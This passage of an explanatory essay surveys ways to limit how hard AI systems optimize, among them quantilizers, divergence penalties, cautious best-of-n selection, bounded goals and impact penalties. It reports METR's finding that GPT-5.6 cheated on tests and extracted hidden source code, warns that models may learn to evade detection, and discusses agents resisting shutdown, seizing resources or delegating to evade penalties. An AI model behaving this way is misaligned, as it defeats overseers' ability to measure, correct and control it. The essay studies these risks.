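| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, by that standard, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so this figure, the lowest of three, could be too low. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

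The finding shows that a test score can lose much of its meaning when the system being tested looks for ways around the test. It doesn't show that training overoptimized a particular reward, and METR notes that the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that this cheating was easy to see. It credited OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, that could be because they have learned to evade detection.

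## Quantilizers and other limits on how hard a system optimizes

A designer who can't find every flaw in a reward can limit how hard the system pursues it, so that the remaining flaws do less damage. Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named this problem "mild optimization" in a 2016 research agenda. Taylor et al. (2016) wanted systems that would achieve a goal fairly well without using every resource and trick available. They noted that many AI systems were already mild, but only because they lacked the ability to optimize harder. Game developers sometimes made a program mild on purpose by limiting how many moves ahead it searched, because their real goal, a good contest for the player, was hard to specify.

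The agenda called mild optimization a wide-open field, and ten years later the problem still has no general solution. Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, has attracted mostly theoretical work. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* lists 19 forum posts on the subject from 2015 to 2025 and describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Companies that train language models do routinely limit optimization, but they use a simpler method, penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

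### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a distribution that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, each weighted by how likely a human is to take it.
2. Rank the actions by estimated utility.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution and discard the rest.
4. Choose at random from what remains, in proportion to the original probabilities.

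When q is 1, the system simply imitates the human. As q approaches zero, it maximizes utility among the actions a human might take.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's idea, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human traders are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, whose profits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The most profitable plan would also crash the market and do 500 worth of damage, which the system's estimate leaves out.

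| q | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected damage | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 100 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 10 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 (maximization) | 100 | Certain | 500 | −400 |

The best value of q here is 0.1. The designer can find it without knowing which plan is dangerous, but needs to know how much damage the traders' own choices do on average. If that average were 5 instead of 0.5, the best q would be about 0.3.

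The guarantee behind this has a two-line proof. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a)

The first line holds because the quantilizer either discards an action or multiplies its probability by at most 1/q, so that the probabilities of the top fraction q add up to 1. Multiplying both sides by the action's harm and summing over all actions gives the second line. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If a random action from that distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

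Taylor also proved that, for a given worst-case limit on harm, no other strategy achieves a higher expected utility. If a strategy chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Taylor et al. thought the main difficulty was finding a distribution from which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% is good enough to do the job. These requirements conflict when the job is beyond what people can usually do. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a certain cancer, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find one reliably, and the guarantee then allows a billionfold increase in harm.

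Even a hundredfold increase may be too much. If one in 50 decisions drawn from the trusted distribution causes some accident, the upper limit on that accident's probability for q = 0.01 is 2, which rules out nothing, since no probability can exceed 1. The guarantee also doesn't make disasters less severe. A one-in-ten-thousand risk may be acceptable for a single decision, but a system that made 10,000 such decisions a day could cause about one disaster a day.

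A series of choices weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the trusted distribution picks each one independently with probability 1 in 100, so the full sequence has a chance of one in a million. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 at every step can pick each action up to ten times as often, which can raise the chance of the sequence a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. Applying q = 0.1 once, to whole three-step plans, would limit the increase to tenfold. But the system would then have to estimate the utility of whole plans, and it would select far less strongly among them.

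The proof also counts harm separately from any benefits that the utility estimate leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the case where a designer knows only the net effect. Suppose half of a person's possible actions each do 1,000 units of good, the other half each do 1,000 units of harm, and the estimate omits both. The omitted effects average zero, so the person's behaviour looks safe. If the harmful actions rank higher on the estimate, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only harmful actions. Carey proved that when omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. Quantilizing has the best guarantee when the omitted benefits have an upper limit, as they do if the estimate never undervalues an action.

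It is also unclear whether a quantilizer would remain one. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve the method when it improves itself or builds other systems. MIRI had suggested that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. How unlikely it is depends on whose actions make up the distribution. AI engineers routinely train systems to maximize rewards, so a quantilizer based on their actions might often build maximizers.

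Competition creates pressure to lower q. In the trading example, a firm that uses 0.01 instead of 0.1 earns 99.5 instead of 95, and nine times out of ten nothing goes wrong. Investors could easily conclude that it has the better system. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers are unlikely to be cost-effective, because they restrict all of a system's planning, even where there is no danger. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and the paper acknowledges that most ways of limiting optimization remain untested in the most advanced systems.

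### Experiments with quantilizers

The published tests use small simulated worlds. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues placed an agent on a grid with up to four good squares, each worth 0.9, and one faulty square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. Ordinary learning agents could not overcome the false reward, while quantilizing helped. With four good squares, an agent that always goes to the square with the highest apparent reward gets 0, but one that divides its time equally among all five squares gets an average of 0.72.

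Carey tried three harder tasks with human demonstrations. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its reward measured only how far it leaned forward. The agent that maximized this reward leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored indefinitely.

The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true goal in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at a task with a car in a valley. The theoretical guarantee applied in only one of the three tasks, pinball. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations, and a smaller q leaves fewer to learn from, which may partly explain why they did worse than imitation in two tasks.

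### Penalties for divergence

A designer who uses a KL penalty maximizes λ times the average reward, minus the divergence from the starting model, where λ sets how hard the system optimizes. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(λs), where s is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. With λ = 1, if one answer scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e², or about 7.4.

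If all scores lie between −1 and 1, no answer can become more than e^(2λ) times as likely as before. Such a penalty therefore gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, and λ = 2.3 gives roughly the hundredfold limit of q = 0.01. Without a limit on scores, this guarantee no longer holds. Total divergence is a poor safeguard against rare disasters. In the example of heavy-tailed errors, a model can raise the rate of a one-in-a-million answer to one in 100 with a divergence of only 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise it only to one in 10,000, even though its divergence can reach log 100, or 4.6.

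Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason for using such penalties anyway. They imagine an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. A very capable agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests for danger. An agent that acted at random would achieve little but also do little harm.

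Marklund and colleagues' baseline is the best behaviour available without any knowledge of the goal or the environment. They proved that however little information a designer can give about the true goal, some proxy and some value of λ will do better than this baseline, provided that the baseline behaviours that look equally good differ in their real value. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", establishes that a useful amount of optimization exists, but not how to find it or how large the gain will be.

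Marklund and colleagues' argument that full maximization would be catastrophic depends on how much information a safe reward needs. Under their assumptions, the minimum number of bits is K/p. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over possible environments, and K grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If optimizing an arbitrary reward achieves a value of about 0.01 and the safety threshold is 0.5, K is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is no obstacle. They think the real requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes, because describing one outcome in full might take terabytes. Their conclusion therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among those an agent might aim for, and a sceptic should question that premise.

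### Best-of-n selection with caution

Best-of-n selection already limits harm in much the same way as a quantilizer. It can only choose an answer that appears among the n candidates, and the chance that a given answer appears is at most n times its original probability. Choosing from 100 candidates can therefore increase expected harm at most a hundredfold, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizer does slightly better under that limit, since its choices average the 99.5th percentile of estimated utility, compared with the 99th for best-of-100. With 60,000 candidates, the limit is too loose to be much use.

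*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where the true reward peaks. As with early stopping, finding this point requires some measure of the true reward.

Another approach is to distrust high scores for unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network on a language model's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. The network predicts less accurately for unfamiliar kinds of answer, so its error roughly measures how unusual an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score before choosing the highest-scoring one. This reverses a technique that makes learning agents curious by rewarding them for reaching states they predict badly.

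Yu and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, using up to 512 candidates per question. They trained the small network only on questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of candidates, then the accuracy with 512, both in per cent.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty for strangeness alone | Both |
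|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K with 512 candidates, the combined method was 9.6 points more accurate than the reward model alone. Its accuracy was still 1.5 points below its peak, so the method reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. This result supports caution, but it is also evidence that this reward model was of little use outside easy problems.

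Familiarity can also depend on fairly superficial features. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think this happened mainly because the answer didn't follow the required format, so the penalty might have missed a wrong answer in the right format. They also found that the method worked less well with larger networks, which predicted the reward model's activity more accurately, probably because these networks could also predict its activity on strange answers.

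Yu and colleagues compare this with an earlier method by Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025), which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original one. That method has strong guarantees, and its performance doesn't fall as the number of candidates grows. But according to Yu and colleagues, it has difficulty outperforming ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n, because it penalizes unusual answers whether they are good or bad.

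### Shorter horizons

Designers can also limit how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If its training rewards the final result, it may learn to write weak tests that any program would pass. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training each step separately and adding a reward for work that an overseer approves of in advance. The overseer doesn't have to spot the trick, because weak tests don't look very useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this as the only method of limited optimization that researchers have tried in frontier systems. The method's drawback is that the agent may not learn long-term plans that the overseer wouldn't have thought of.

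### Familiar behaviour and Bateson's argument

Quantilizers, divergence penalties and cautious selection all keep a system close to behaviour that people already know. They resemble the farmer's decision to plant some of the hardy crop only because neighbours have grown it for longer. This approach fits Bateson's argument that extremes are dangerous partly because nobody has experience of them, but it doesn't depend on his claims about optima or flexibility.

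An intermediate strength of optimization can be best, as with q in the trading example, but a system optimizing at that strength may still push the variables it controls to their limits. Suppose a quantilizer's trusted distribution consisted of German foresters' planting plans from the late nineteenth century. If most of those plans covered the land with spruce, the quantilizer would usually do the same, and the forest would be just as exposed to bark beetles.

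Staying close to familiar behaviour does not by itself keep options in reserve either. A quantilizer that imitated ambulance managers who send every spare vehicle on routine trips would leave none free for a train crash. To keep some free, its designer would have to include spare vehicles in the utility estimate or have it imitate managers who had held some back.

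## Bounded goals and protected options in AI design

A designer who wants an AI system to keep some ambulances free can build that aim into its goal. The designer can give the system a range to stay within for each quantity it controls, as in Ashby's account of survival, or penalize it for closing off options. The ranges correspond to Bateson's claim about optima, and the penalties to his budget of flexibility.

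### Agents with set points

In 2014 the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin applied homeostasis to reinforcement learning. Their agent has internal variables, such as its levels of food and water, each with a set point. Its drive, D, measures how far the variables are from their set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

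In a simple version, the drive D is the sum of the squared distances from the set points. Suppose both set points are 100, and the agent has 60 units of food and 90 of water. Its drive is 40² + 10², or 1,700. Ten units of food would reduce this by 700 and ten of water by only 100, so the agent eats. Once its food level reaches 100, another ten units would bring a reward of −100.

This agent still maximizes its total reward, so the economist's point about completing the objective applies to it, but the reward now discourages excess.

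*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) uses a squared drive in a small simulated world. Energy has a set point of zero, falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The run ends if energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. An agent that starts at the set point would starve after 334 steps without food, and eleven meals in quick succession would also end the run.

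Several needs are harder to manage than one. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) tests agents that need several resources, each most plentiful in a different part of the map. While an agent stays in one place to restock, its other supplies run down. Agents with a separate learner for each need did better than agents with a single learner for all of them.

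### Aspirations

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues designed agents that don't maximize their main goal. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the goal is an "aspiration set", a region of acceptable totals for one or more measures. The agent acts so that the expected totals fall inside this region, and uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. Because the region's shape already accounts for any trade-offs between the measures, the agent never merges them into a single score.

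Suppose one plan would produce 40 paperclips, another would produce 240, and the aspiration is 100. The agent can choose the smaller plan with probability 0.7 and the larger with probability 0.3, since 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 240 = 100.

But this agent never makes 100 paperclips. An expected value inside a range is a weak guarantee when each outcome matters. Blood glucose that is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.22 per cent has an expected value of 0.12, well within Ashby's limits, but both levels are outside them. The designer would have to use the other criteria to exclude such extremes.

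### Testing agents on bounded goals

Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle goals of this kind. In some, an agent loses points for having too much food or drink as well as too little. In others, the agent has to let food regrow, balance gold against silver, or share food with another agent.

Pihlakas tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three network designs. For comparison, he included an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. The table shows average scores on maps the agents had not seen in training.

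| Task | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More food is always better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink in a range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Let food regrow | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Share food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best trained agent and GPT-4o-mini were almost perfect when more food was always better, but about as bad as the random agent when food had an upper limit. On the regrowth task, the random agent did best because it found food so slowly that the food spread across the map.

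These scores don't show that the agents overate. GPT-4o-mini's score with two needs is exactly twice its score with one, and some of the trained agents got the same two scores on a different version of the tests. Agents that never ate or drank would naturally score this way, since their hunger and thirst would grow the same way on every map. GPT-4o-mini also had only one trial per task.

There is clearer evidence of excess in a simpler set of tests that uses only text. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku four tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps each:

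- harvest a regrowing stock of potatoes at a steady rate
- keep one internal level near its target despite random changes
- keep two independent levels near their targets
- divide up to ten units a step between two goals with diminishing returns

Both models could usually keep one level near its target. With the potatoes, GPT-4o mini harvested too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much.

With two levels, both models sometimes kept raising one level far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini held both levels close to their target of 100 for about 40 steps, then let one rise until it finished 227 above target. In another, it repeatedly increased its consumption by five units, reaching 325 in a single step, and one level finished 10,978 above target. Neither trial involved a trade-off, because the levels were independent and the resources were unlimited.

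In one trial of the task with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the same goal from step 11 onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the reward for each goal were the square root of its total, the combined reward would be 45.2, compared with 49.6 for an even split. A hint about balancing the goals improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still neglected one goal completely in at least one trial.

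Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often the models failed. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports only that some trials succeeded to the end and that a model which started to fail usually didn't recover. They have a good reason not to average the curves, since failures begin at different steps and can affect either goal, but they could still have counted the failed trials. Ten trials would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If three failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

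It is also unclear whether these models were maximizing anything. Language models tend to continue patterns, and a model that has just consumed 15, 20 and 25 units may choose 30 because it comes next. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this among several possible explanations. Hiding the models' earlier choices from them would be a good test, since the tasks didn't strictly require the models to see those choices. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

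*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) similarly argues that a model that protects living things in obvious cases may still make ecological decisions that irreversibly destroy them if its instructions set a quota or make one metric its only objective.

### Exactly 100 paperclips

Even an agent that perfectly understood the upper limits of its goals could use unlimited resources. Suppose its goal is worth 1 if exactly 100 paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It makes 100, counts them, and is 99% sure that it has succeeded. If each further check cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth of what it was, the expected value rises from 0.99 to 0.999 and then to 0.9999. These gains shrink but never reach zero, and the goal includes no penalty for the resources that checking uses.

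The agent therefore always has a reason to do more to make sure it has met its goal, even though the number of paperclips is limited. It could build better cameras, guard the paperclips against theft, or acquire more computers to work out whether its sensors are faulty. It could also resist being switched off, since it couldn't protect the paperclips afterward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version of this argument with a million paperclips in *Superintelligence* (2014).

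*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a system with an easy, direct way to reach its goal could still seek power as well, if it can take many actions and power adds something to its chance of success. People, for example, drink water to stay alive, but they also look after their health in less effective ways.

A designer could count the goal as achieved once the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded. This removes the reason to keep checking, unless the agent also wants to be certain of its 99% estimate. But as Byron's gambler showed, a satisfactory choice isn't necessarily a moderate one. Every plan that reaches 99% is equally acceptable, including one that begins by seizing a factory.

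An aspiration for the expected number of paperclips avoids part of this difficulty. A plan with an expected total of 100 meets the aspiration even if the actual total is uncertain, so the agent gains nothing by checking again. But a plan that seizes the factory can have the same expected total. Whether the agent avoids that plan depends on the safety criteria it uses to choose among plans that meet the aspiration.

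Penalizing effort works better in the simple case. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent makes the next check, which gains 0.009, and skips the one after, which gains only 0.0009. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent uses. If it covers only the agent's own electricity, the agent can avoid the penalty by handing the checking to another machine.

Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that having several bounded goals reduces an AI's incentive for extreme behaviour, because each goal has an optimal zone. This helps when resources are scarce, since time spent guarding paperclips, for example, is taken from other goals. But an agent with plenty of resources could meet all its goals and use its remaining resources to make more certain of them.

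Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert describe low impact as a separate objective for an agent to weigh alongside a task such as making money. An agent that seized a factory would then do badly on its low-impact objective. Impact is difficult to define without listing every kind of harm in advance.

### Charging for lost options

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a general definition in 2018, which they called relative reachability. The agent pays a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing:

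penalty = (1/N) Σ max(R₀(s) − R(s), 0)

N is the number of possible states. R(s) measures how easily the agent can now reach state s, on a scale from 0 (it can never get there) to 1 (it is already there). R₀(s) is the same measure for the situation that would exist if the agent had not acted. The designer multiplies the penalty by a weight, β, and subtracts the result from the reward.

In one grid-world test, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. An ordinary agent takes the shortest route, while an agent with the reachability penalty takes the longer one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a box in the corner puts 40% of states out of reach and the longer route scores 2 points less. The agent with the penalty takes the longer route if 0.4β is more than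 2, so the penalty's weight, β, has to exceed 5.

This penalty is the AI design closest to Bateson's budget of flexibility, because it directly measures lost potential for change. In the worked illustration of his mechanism, raising x to 0.9 leaves only 2.7% of the combinations of the other three variables. The penalty counts the other 97.3% as lost if x can't come back down, but it is small if x can fall quickly, because those combinations remain almost as easy to reach. The formula therefore accounts for reversibility, a condition that Bateson left unstated.

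It also provides the unit of measurement that Bateson's budget lacked, but only by weighting every state equally. A state in which a cup is an inch to the left counts as much as one in which a patient is alive. Designers can change the weights, but then they have to decide which options matter.

In 2019, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that the agent doesn't pursue. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could achieve each of these goals after acting with how well it could after doing nothing. The method penalizes any difference, whether a loss or a gain. Randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing the box into the corner.

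The penalty must cover gains in options as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch keeps more options open, so a penalty only for losses gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. Turner and colleagues' agent allowed the shutdown in their off-switch test. Their method also partly addresses the paperclip objection, since an agent that seized a factory would become better able to achieve many other goals and would be penalized for that.

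The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too large, the agent does nothing, and if it is too small, the agent may cause the harm anyway. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the agent might also build a second agent to do the work without the penalty, while keeping its own abilities almost unchanged.

In 2020, Turner and other colleagues tried the method in SafeLife, a larger simulated world where patterns of cells grow and interact. Agents using a single random auxiliary goal caused fewer side effects while still doing their tasks. SafeLife is much more complex than the box puzzle but far simpler than the computer networks where AI agents now work.

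Krakovna and colleagues found a different problem the same year, when they rewarded agents for remaining able to do possible future tasks. An agent with this reward may interfere with people's choices, for example by stopping someone from eating a meal because a future task could require the food. They corrected this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the agent. Bateson's ecologist, who has to be tyrannical to protect a city's flexibility, would interfere similarly.

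Whose options the agent protects also matters. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its own options open, often by avoiding shutdown. An agent that maximizes its own flexibility would therefore behave much like the power-seeking systems safety researchers fear.

### From organisms to machines

The case for bounded goals relies partly on biology. Animals have many needs, and they usually stop eating, drinking or warming themselves when they have had enough. Pihlakas suggests that too much of a good thing is harmful for most or even all biological objectives, a claim close to Bateson's. If evolution repeatedly produced creatures with bounded needs, engineers have some reason to think bounded goals can guide capable agents in a complicated world.

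Heylighen uses an idea from Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, to explain where these needs come from. An animal's sense of taste acts as a proxy for natural selection by making the animal spit out a bitter berry before it can be poisoned. This also explains why evolved limits can fail. A taste for sugar that suited people when sweet food was scarce now leads many to eat too much of it.

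The same account weakens the case for copying biology, because Heylighen describes the whole system of evolved values as aimed at maximizing fitness. Bounded needs can serve a goal that has no upper limit. A rabbit stops eating when it is full, but the descendants of about two dozen rabbits released in Australia in 1859 overran much of the continent. Software can multiply too, and bounding each agent's goals doesn't limit the number of copies.

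Bounded needs don't make an agent considerate. An agent with a set point for its own energy has no direct reason to care whether another agent starves. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it. The partner's concern comes from a separately added link between the two agents' internal states, which makes one agent's shortage also affect the other.

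AI systems also face different selection pressures from animals. An animal that drank without limit would die, so its body limits how much it drinks. When a video website's AI system raises revenue but harms users' well-being, the company may keep the system because of the added revenue. Copying an animal's set points into an AI system therefore doesn't reproduce the selection pressure that maintains them in animals.

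Heylighen draws a more reassuring conclusion from this difference. He argues that language models lack any drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources, because they didn't evolve to keep themselves alive. He also thinks a complete utility function for the real world is impossible to compute. In his view, this rules out the scenario in which almost any goal leads a superintelligent system to seek power. He thinks the real task is to make sure that language models apply the human values they have learned from text.

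His point about origins is a good reason not to assume that AI systems have animal instincts, but a system can do harm without an evolved drive or a complete utility function. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during METR's tests. GPT-4o mini raised one level by more than 10,000 units even though its reward discouraged this.

The connection between Bateson and these designs appears to be an analogy that later readers drew. Pihlakas's benchmark papers come very close to Bateson's position, but they support it with textbooks on physiology and economics and don't cite him. The work on relative reachability and attainable utility preservation also developed without drawing on him. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) does cite Bateson, and it describes Ashby's homeostat as seeking viability rather than optimality. But its subject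 is machine learning in government, and it cites Bateson for the view that people have to deal with complex systems by experiment because they can't fully know them.
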